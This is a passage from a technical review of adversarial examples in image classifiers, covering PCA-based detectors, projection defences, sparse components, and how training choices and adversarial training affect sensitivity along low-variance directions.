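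PERT depends on the classifier's response, but it does not show that networks are especially sensitive in low-variance directions, because Yadav and colleagues did not add noise of the same size to other components for comparison. Noise in any set of directions could push an image back across a boundary it has only just crossed.

In *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022) train a detector on clean images alone, so it learns what is normal without needing examples of attacks. The detector's inputs are the image's 32 lowest-variance coefficients and 13 numbers that measure how sharply the loss curves at the image and inside the network.

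They justify the choice of coefficients with a short derivation. Let λ be the variance of clean images along a component, and δ a perturbation that is independent of the image. Since the part of δ along any one component is no longer than δ, the variance of the perturbed images is at most λ + ‖δ‖². Relative to clean images, it is at most

1 + ‖δ‖² / λ,

which grows as λ shrinks. (The paper omits the square in this last step.) This is only an upper bound, and the perturbation would have to lie entirely along one component to reach it. Adversarial perturbations also depend on the image, contrary to the assumption.

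Even a perturbation spread evenly over all directions is easiest to detect in the last components, because clean images vary least there. If it raises the average variance of CIFAR-10's last 1,024 components to seven times its normal value, it raises the average variance of the first 16 by only about 0.003%. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a detector that used the 32 leading coefficients did no better than chance (AUROC 0.500).

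They also measured the variance that different perturbations add along the last component. FGSM perturbations came much closer to the upper bound than Gaussian or uniform noise did, so FGSM puts more energy there than random noise does. Mouton's DeepFool perturbations showed no such excess in the lowest-variance group. This difference may be because FGSM limits the change to each pixel, while DeepFool minimizes the perturbation's Euclidean length.

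The full detector had an overall AUROC of 0.949 on CIFAR-10, 0.897 on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 0.946 on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the 32 coefficients alone gave 0.885 and curvature alone gave 0.860. The overall scores are averages over eight attacks of very different sizes. The AUROC was above 0.99 for PGD and FGSM with changes of 8/255 per pixel, but for DeepFool it was 0.846 on CIFAR-10 and 0.733 on CIFAR-100.

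AutoAttack, usually one of the strongest tests of a defence, was easy to detect. Cheng and colleagues suspect that combining several attacks leaves more traces. A simpler explanation is that they let AutoAttack change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is visible to a person and nearly ten times the limit for the other attacks that restrict the change per pixel.

They then tested images made to fool a network other than the protected one. The AUROC for DeepFool on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.846 to 0.590. The 32 coefficients depend on the image and not on the protected network, so the drop suggests that much of the earlier success came from curvature. The drop may also have occurred because the other network needed smaller perturbations.

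All eight attacks in the study by Cheng and colleagues, and those that Yadav and colleagues used, targeted only the classifier. Neither set of results shows how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it, a test the 2016 detector failed.

### The components of a single image

Principal component analysis takes a lot of computation for large photographs because the covariance matrix has a row and a column for every pixel value. Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, avoid this by analysing one image at a time. They treat each of the 224 rows of an ImageNet photograph as a data point, which gives at most 224 components. Each image therefore has its own components, and a low-variance component is a direction in which the rows of that image, rather than the training data, vary little.

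One detector removes components one by one, starting with those that contribute least to the image, until the predicted class changes. It records the number of components at that point and the network's probability for the original prediction. A second classifier uses these two numbers to predict whether the image is adversarial.

Jere and colleagues tested three networks with three attacks, using 100 adversarial images for each combination and 128 clean ones. The detector was right 94.81% of the time when they trained and tested it on the same network and attack, and 93.36% of the time when these differed. They did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

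Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, repeated the experiment with a wider range of attacks and called the earlier results "highly optimistic". They also tried to correct the classification. If the predicted class changes as components are removed, their method returns the first new class. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18, with a logistic regression as the detector.

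| Attack and its size setting | Accuracy at telling adversarial from clean images | Adversarial images restored to the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.03 | 69.5% | 28.1% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 64.0% | 11.1% |
| FGSM, 0.5 | 81.0% | 1.6% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 79.5% | 55.5% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 58.5% | 37.6% |
| DeepFool, 0.01 | 83.5% | 46.8% |
| DeepFool, 0.1 | 84.5% | 41.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.0% | 100% |

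The perfect score against the Carlini–Wagner attack is only slightly better than the 96.4% achieved by choosing the network's second-ranked class. Choosing that class works because the attack raises the wrong class just above the right one, which usually stays in second place. Against PGD and DeepFool, however, the second-ranked class was right at most about 10% of the time, and removing components did far better. Some of the perturbation's effect must therefore depend on detail in the removed components.

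On another network, VGG-11, the method corrected 83.4% of Carlini–Wagner images. Gupte and colleagues suspect that an attacker who knew about the defence could bypass it.

### Projecting inputs onto the leading components

A projection removes the low-variance part of every input, whether or not it looks suspicious. With u₁, …, u_k as the leading components, it replaces x with

x̄ + Σ [uᵢ · (x − x̄)] uᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, k.

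Any perturbation in the discarded directions disappears completely, while any perturbation in the retained directions passes through unchanged.

The protection that projection gives a linear classifier with weights w depends on a, the share of w's squared length that lies in the retained directions. The best perturbation against the unprotected classifier points along w. Projection reduces its effect to a times the original, so it would have to be 1/a times as long to work. An attacker who knows about the projection can put the whole perturbation into the retained directions, where it needs to be only 1/√a times as long. If a is 10%, an attacker who doesn't know about the projection needs a perturbation ten times as long as before, and one who does needs a perturbation about three times as long. Testing only against attackers who don't know about the projection therefore makes it look much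 stronger than it is.

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, proposed discarding low-variance components as a defence and tested it against attackers who knew about it. They argue that a classifier can give a component with variance λ a weight of about 1/√λ, which lets a low-variance component influence the output as much as a high-variance one. Discarding the low-variance components removes these large weights.

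They also tried anti-whitening, which shrinks low-variance coefficients further instead of enlarging them. If it multiplies each coefficient by its standard deviation, for example, a perturbation of 0.3 along a component with a standard deviation of 0.01 shrinks to 0.003. The classifier could undo this with weights 100 times as large, but regularization discourages such weights.

They report that an attacker who knew of the transformations needed about twice the resources to fool the classifier.

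Carlini and Wagner tested the projection on MNIST with 26 fully connected networks, using between 9 and 784 components. Accuracy was at least 97% with more than 25 components and lower with fewer. The most robust of these networks used the first 25 components, and fooling it required perturbations nearly three times as large as fooling the network that used all 784. However, an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more robust and more accurate, at 99.5%.

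Carlini and Wagner also projected the digits, converted them back into images and trained a convolutional network on those. This network was no more robust than one trained on the original digits, so the fully connected design was not the only problem.

#### The cost in accuracy

MNIST is a favourable case because 25 components are enough to recognize most digits. CIFAR-10 needs far more. Prach and Lampert's network reached 91% accuracy with the first 512 components but only 43% with the first 16. If a network were equally sensitive in every direction, keeping 512 of the 3,072 components would make the shortest successful perturbation √6, or about 2.4, times as long. Carlini and Wagner measured an average length of 0.169 units, which would increase to about 0.41. Changes of up to 8/255 per pixel can be up to 1.74 units long, so they could still easily be long enough to fool the network. Keeping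 only 16 components would make the shortest successful perturbation about 14 times as long, but the network would misclassify most images.

Accuracy falls because removing the perturbation also removes class information, just as projecting onto wing length would discard the beak in the bird and insect example.

*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) makes a similar objection. It says that the projection is ineffective against attackers with full knowledge of the model and that image classifiers need too much detail for heavy compression. It recommends dimensionality reduction for novelty detection instead, where a model learns what one class looks like and flags everything else. Such a model doesn't need the fine differences between many classes.

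Even on simpler data, the number of components can determine whether a projection increases or reduces robustness. *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness* (Alemany and Pissinou, 2020) tested principal component analysis on time series and concluded that it was not a consistent defence. Robustness was 24.39% higher with 11 components than for a model trained on the original data, but 43.90% lower with 18 and 60.98% lower with 6. Accuracy without an attack stayed between 95% and 99%, so it did not reflect these differences. The ranking also depends on the measure of robustness. The model with 18 components did best when robustness was measured by the perturbation size an attack needed for a 30% success rate, which was 0.76, compared with 0.40 for 11 components and 0.34 for 6.

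#### Sparse components

An ordinary principal component usually involves nearly every pixel. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, replace these components with sparse ones, which involve only a few pixels each. They compared the two kinds of projection on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs, using a small nonlinear network to classify the projected images. As the attacks became stronger, accuracy fell more slowly with sparse components, whether attackers knew the whole model or could only observe its outputs. The comparison is between two kinds of components, so it doesn't establish that either projection is better than an undefended convolutional network.

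Their theory gives the exact sensitivity that remains after projection when the classifier is linear. Let the rows of W be the components, u the classifier's weights on them and m the margin between its outputs. No perturbation changes the class if its Euclidean length is less than

m / ‖Wᵀu‖₂,

or if its largest change to any pixel is less than

m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. For ordinary principal components, ‖Wᵀu‖₂ is just ‖u‖₂, because the components are perpendicular and have length one. The projection therefore does nothing to reduce sensitivity in the retained directions.

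Sparsity can reduce sensitivity to attacks that limit the change per pixel. A unit-length component spread evenly over 784 pixels has entries of 1/28, which sum to 28. If it is spread evenly over 49 pixels instead, its entries are 1/7 and sum to 7, so an attacker would have to change each pixel four times as much for the same weight and margin.

Steunou and colleagues' definitions don't support their claim that sparsity also improves the guarantee for Euclidean length. They define sparse components to have length one, just like ordinary components, so a weight of 1 on a single component gives ‖Wᵀu‖₂ = 1 for both. Sparse components also need not be perpendicular, and when they aren't, the worst case can be worse than for ordinary components. Any improvement against Euclidean attacks must come from the weights or margins that the classifier learns.

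### What the results imply about the cause of sensitivity

A successful detector shows that a particular attack left unusual values in low-variance components, but not that the network is especially sensitive in those directions. If a network were equally sensitive in every direction, perturbations would be spread evenly over all components and would stand out only where the data hardly vary. Most explanations of the sensitivity therefore predict that large enough perturbations will be detectable, so detection scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

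Evasion is more informative because it shows that the sensitivity is not confined to the lowest-variance components. An attacker can fool the classifier and still leave the late coefficients looking normal, so there must also be decision boundaries close to the data in other directions. The sensitivity may still be greater along the lowest-variance components.

The projection experiments on MNIST give a rough estimate of how much of the fully connected network's sensitivity lies in the leading components. If the network had been equally sensitive in all 784 directions, keeping only the first 25 components would have made the shortest adversarial perturbation √(784/25), or 5.6, times as long. It actually became nearly three times as long, which suggests that those 25 components accounted for about 11% of the squared length of the network's gradient, compared with the 3% expected under equal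 sensitivity. The leading components therefore mattered more than average, but most of the total sensitivity was in the other 759. The estimate is rough because Carlini and Wagner trained a separate network for each number of components.

The convolutional network gained nothing, which suggests that its shortest perturbations already lay mostly in the leading components. This agrees with the small low-frequency margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured in convolutional networks on MNIST. Both networks learned from the same digits, so the difference between them must come from their architectures or how those interact with training.

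The fully connected network's sensitivity in the discarded directions could come from fitted noise or from initial weights that training never removed. Repeating the projection experiment with much smaller initial weights would help distinguish these explanations. If leftover weights were responsible, the network that uses all 784 components should become more robust, and projecting onto 25 should add much less robustness. If fitted noise were responsible, the projection should help about as much as before.

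## Which changes to training reduce the sensitivity?

Researchers who attribute the sensitivity to fitting noise recommend regularization or early stopping. Those who attribute it to slow convergence recommend training for longer or using a second-order method that learns faster along low-variance directions. Both can be right, because low-variance directions carry class information in some datasets and only noise in others. The best choice also depends on the size of the perturbations.

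### When to stop and when to continue

A linear regression with two input directions is enough to show this. As before, the inputs have a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.0001 along the other. Scetbon and Dohmatob give a formula for the adversarial risk of a model with weights w under perturbations of length up to r:

E² + r²‖w‖² + 1.6 · r · E · ‖w‖

Here E is the model's root-mean-square error without an attack. The table shows the formula's results for a model that has finished training and for one that stopped after learning only the high-variance direction. The true weight of the low-variance direction is 10 if it carries real signal and 0 if it carries only noise. In the noise case, the fully trained model still gives it a weight of 3.16.

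| Low-variance direction | Perturbation length | Risk when fully trained | Risk when stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only noise | 0.005 | 0.0021 | 0.00003 |
| Only noise | 0.3 | 1.04 | 0.09 |
| Real signal | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.011 |
| Real signal | 0.3 | 9.1 | 0.15 |

If the direction contains only noise, stopping early gives a lower risk at both perturbation lengths. If it contains real signal, finishing the training cuts the risk by three quarters under the small perturbation but makes it about 60 times as high under the large one.

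Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that the fully trained weights are the most robust possible up to a perturbation length of

√(2/π) · ‖w₀‖ / √(Σ w₀ᵢ²/λᵢ),

where w₀ is the true weights and λᵢ is the variance along direction i. In the example with real signal, this is 0.008. Against anything longer, smaller weights do better. The result assumes unlimited data, so label noise plays no part in it. The classifier for birds and insects showed the same trade-off.

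### A test for a given dataset

To choose a remedy for a real dataset, a researcher needs to know whether its low-variance directions add anything to what the other directions already reveal about the class. One way to find out would be to take a band of low-variance principal components and train the same network on three versions of the images:

- **No band:** only the components with more variance than the band.
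- **Real band:** those components plus the band.
- **Shuffled band:** the same as the real band, but with the band's coefficients swapped at random between images, which preserves their variance but removes their connection with the class.

If the real band gives a lower loss on held-out images than both alternatives, it contains extra class information, and longer or second-order training should help against small perturbations. If the real and shuffled bands both lower the training loss but not the held-out loss, the network is fitting noise, and regularization or early stopping is the better choice.

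The researcher should multiply the band's coefficients by a constant so that their variance is similar to that of the other components, because slow learning could otherwise make an informative band look useless. The comparison should include loss as well as accuracy, since only a few images may need the band.

The test has to measure additional information, as filtering experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show. On MNIST, the high frequencies alone were enough to recognize nearly every digit, but training on low-pass digits did not lower accuracy, so the high frequencies added nothing measurable to the low ones. On CIFAR-10, removing the high frequencies from the training images lowered accuracy slightly. The proposed test would therefore support longer training more strongly on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, although MNIST accuracies above 99% leave little room to detect a benefit there.

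### What each remedy should do

The table combines the predictions of the frozen-weight, noise-fitting and slow-convergence accounts for plain gradient descent in a network with a fully connected first layer. In this setting, weights in zero-variance directions keep their initial values.

| Remedy | Zero-variance directions | Low-variance directions with only noise | Low-variance directions with class information |
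|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller starting weights | Less sensitivity | Less leftover sensitivity, but training can still fit noise | Little effect on what the network eventually learns |
| Weight decay | Less sensitivity as the frozen weights fade | Less sensitivity | Less sensitivity, but useful weights shrink too |
| Early stopping | No effect on the frozen weights | Less fitted noise, but more of the random starting weights remain | The feature stays partly unlearned, which helps only against larger perturbations |
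| Longer or second-order training | No effect on the frozen weights, though the boundary recedes slowly as the output grows | More fitted noise, but less of the random starting weights | The network learns the feature, which helps against small perturbations |
| Adversarial training | Less sensitivity, because the perturbed images vary in these directions | Less sensitivity | Less sensitivity if the perturbations can cancel the feature |

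Early stopping and longer training each have two opposing effects on noisy directions, so neither is safe without measurements.

Adversarial training can change the weights that ordinary training leaves frozen in empty directions, where the training data doesn't vary. PGD perturbs images by following the input gradient, which depends partly on these weights, so the perturbed images have a component in the empty directions. Gradient descent can then reduce the weights there.

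### How adversarial training treats small features

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst perturbation of each image:

minimize over θ the average of max L(θ; x + δ, y), taken over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

At each training step, PGD searches for a perturbation δ that raises the loss, and gradient descent then updates the weights θ using the perturbed image and its correct label y.

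For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation lowers the output for the correct class by ε‖w‖. Suppose the class averages are +m and −m along each of k directions, and the classifier gives each direction a weight of a. Together the features contribute kam to the output, and the perturbation removes εa√k. If these are the classifier's only features, they remain useful on average only when

√k · m > ε.

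A feature with m = 0.01 in a single direction is useless against perturbations of 0.1, but two hundred such features are still useful together because their combined size is √200 × 0.01, or about 0.14. Whether adversarial training suppresses low-variance features therefore depends on their combined size.

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) distinguishes attack directions that a classifier can defend without losing accuracy from those it can defend only by giving up some accuracy. Directions that contain only noise should belong to the first group, since an accurate classifier does not need them.

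### A small feature that changes the whole boundary

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used their second artificial dataset to show how much a small shift in the training inputs can matter. One coordinate is +ε for one class and −ε for the other, so a linear boundary can separate them. Along another coordinate, the classes alternate every 10 units. Each of the 10,000 inputs also has 98 coordinates of noise with a standard deviation of 1.

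Ten-layer networks trained on versions of the data with ε below about 0.2 used the alternating feature and were almost invariant along the linear one. As ε increased, the trained networks switched abruptly near 0.5 to using only the linear feature. Test accuracy was 100% on both sides of the switch, which rules out overfitting as the cause, and changing the random seed made no difference.

After the switch, much smaller perturbations could change the networks' predictions, because a boundary across the linear feature is only about 0.5 units from the inputs, whereas a boundary halfway between alternating groups is 5 units from each. Variance can't explain why the networks use the linear feature either. At ε = 0.5, that feature has a variance of 0.25, compared with 1 for each noise direction and about 1,200 for the alternating feature. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training favours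 boundaries that keep all the inputs of a class in one connected region, preferably joined by straight paths.

Weight decay did not help the networks find the linear solution when ε was below 0.5. With a decay of 0.001, training accuracy ended at 50%, no better than guessing.

Adversarial training with perturbations longer than 0.5 could cancel the linear feature, leaving only the alternating one, which has a much larger margin. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues think adversarial training works this way, by moving the training inputs just far enough to hide some features, so that the network can no longer use them and becomes invariant to them.

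### Where the margins grow

To test the effect on real images, researchers measured the margins of adversarially trained networks at different frequencies. Here, ε is the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbations used in training, and accuracy under attack is measured using projected gradient descent (PGD).

| Network and data | ε | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training | Accuracy under attack after adversarial training |
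|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 2 | 99.35% | 98.32% | 76.01% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.03% | 82.90% | 54.86% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3 | 76.15% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Adversarially trained networks had larger margins than ordinary networks at all frequencies, and the increase was greatest at high frequencies on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was largely insensitive to high frequencies, whereas the ordinary network had small margins across the spectrum.

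Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tracked the perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images throughout training and found that the perturbations' energy stayed concentrated at low frequencies. The network therefore probably didn't rely on high frequencies at any point in training.

They compare this to the artificial data, where moving the inputs along one feature changes the margin along another. The comparison is imperfect. In the artificial data, shrinking the linear feature makes a network insensitive in the direction of the shift and more sensitive along the alternating feature. On CIFAR-10, the margin instead grew most in directions that the perturbations hardly touched.

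A simpler explanation comes from linear regression. As Scetbon and Dohmatob note, the most robust linear model under Euclidean attacks is a form of ridge regression, which multiplies the weight along a direction of variance λ by λ/(λ + k). Suppose the penalty k is 0.1 and two directions have true weights of 1 but variances of 1 and 0.01. Their weights become 0.91 and 0.09, so sensitivity falls by 9% along the high-variance direction and by 91% along the low-variance one. The worst perturbation now has 99% of its energy in the high-variance direction. Margins can therefore grow most where the perturbations have the least energy, even without the abrupt switches that deep networks make.

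Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the experiment on images with their frequencies flipped. They adjusted the attack so that every perturbed image still had valid pixel values when flipped back. The energy of the CIFAR-10 perturbations moved to high frequencies, and the margins reversed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is better evidence that margins follow the data than the results from ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, whose margins were too even for a reversal to show. The data representation still affected the outcome, since DenseNet-121 reached only 42.32% accuracy under attack on flipped images.

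### Moving 100 images

In a further experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested how much a few perturbed images can change a trained network. They took a ResNet-18 that classified 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and chose 100 training images at random. They used DeepFool to move each image just across the decision boundary, kept its correct label, and continued training with these images in place of the originals.

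Test accuracy stayed at 90%. The distance to the boundary along the original perturbations increased greatly around the 100 images, while the boundary around 1,000 unmodified training images changed much less.

Some of this increase was unavoidable, because to classify a moved image correctly, the network has to push the boundary beyond it, which also moves the boundary away from the original. The experiment shows that a network can do this locally without losing accuracy elsewhere. It also suggests that correcting a few images does little to protect the rest, which would explain why adversarial training perturbs the whole training set.

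### Whether perturbed images fill the missing dimensions

Haldar and colleagues, who study the gap between data dimension and input dimension, treat adversarial training as ordinary training on a new dataset that surrounds each image with a ball of radius ε. The balls extend in every direction, so the new data have as many dimensions as the input space. With that gap closed, their theory no longer predicts off-manifold attacks. They think adversarial training needs so much data because filling more dimensions takes more examples.

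According to the slow-convergence account, training with perturbations reduces the sensitivity because they add variance to low-variance features, which speeds up learning there. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, add that the perturbation size ε must be smaller than the gap between the classes, so that the perturbations don't mix them.

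Both explanations are about the whole ball, but PGD doesn't sample it evenly. It searches for the worst point, and on CIFAR-10 the perturbations it found had hardly any energy at high frequencies. As a rough estimate, if pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the last 1,024 principal components of CIFAR-10 have an average variance of about 0.00004. Perturbations of length 1 spread evenly over all directions would add about 0.0003 to each, making the variance nearly ten times as large. Perturbations with only 1% of their energy in those components would add about 0.00001, an increase of roughly a quarter. The smaller increase is closer to what Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observed, although high frequencies only roughly match the last principal components.

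The result of the test with 100 images is also hard to explain by added variance. Those images are 0.2% of the training set, too few to speed up learning much along any direction, yet the boundary around them moved a long way.

Results in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) suggest that filling dimensions with random noise is not enough to protect a network well, and that the shape of the noise matters, especially against stronger attacks. The paper compares several kinds of noise, but does not compare them with adversarial training. Under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, accuracy was 0% without noise, 4% with equal noise in every direction, and 33% with noise whose covariance could favour some directions and correlate them. Equal noise did much better against the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, raising accuracy from 6% to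 59%. These figures may overstate the protection, because noise can make an attack's search less reliable without moving the decision boundary.

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps training perturbations close to the surface, or manifold, on which each class's images lie, which is nearly the opposite of filling the space. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others, the penalty improved robust accuracy, particularly for the rare classes. Without it, the perturbations drifted far from the surface. Adversarial training therefore doesn't need to fill every off-manifold direction to work, and doing so may waste effort when examples are scarce. Off-manifold perturbations could still contribute, though, because the penalty discourages them without forbidding them.

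### Correcting a few directions per image

Adversarial training may need to correct only a few directions around each image. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim compute such directions from the weights and from the values of the hidden units for a given image. For each ReLU layer ℓ, the direction is

W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ ⋯ W_ℓᵀ (σ(z_ℓ) − z_ℓ),

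where z_ℓ is the layer's values before the ReLU function σ. The last factor is the change that the ReLU makes, and the transposed weight matrices carry it back to the input.

Their convolutional network for MNIST has seven such directions per image, after they rewrite its pooling layers as ReLU layers. These directions span the seven-dimensional subspace whose removal eliminated about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations. AutoAttack generated the perturbations, which were up to a tenth as long as the image and fooled the network on 28.01% of the test images before the removal.

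The seven directions are less effective as an attack. Stepping along one direction at a time, with steps up to three times as long as AutoAttack's perturbations, fooled the network on only 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions. Successful perturbations therefore seem to depend on these seven directions but combine them with each other or with something else.

Johnson and Rim then trained a network with a penalty on the corresponding changes in its output, without computing any derivatives with respect to the input. The table compares this network's accuracy under AutoAttack with that of an ordinary network and one trained against 40-step PGD.

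| Perturbation length ÷ image length | Ordinary training | Penalty on the seven changes | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 99.02% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 76.03% |

Against perturbations of 0.10 and 0.15, Johnson and Rim's penalty gave about three quarters of the improvement that PGD training gave, and took less than an eighth of the computing time per epoch. These results are more informative about which directions need correction than the one Johnson and Rim emphasize, that their method matches PGD training against small perturbations. Matching it there is a weak test, because at 0.02 even the ordinary network was less than half a percentage point behind.

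The penalty acts on outputs, so training could also have reduced sensitivity in directions outside the seven. The experiments cover only MNIST, and Johnson and Rim trained from 25 random starts and kept the network with the highest accuracy on unattacked validation images. Their method doesn't use the covariance of the data, so the results don't show whether the seven directions have high or low variance. Projecting them onto the principal components of MNIST would show which.
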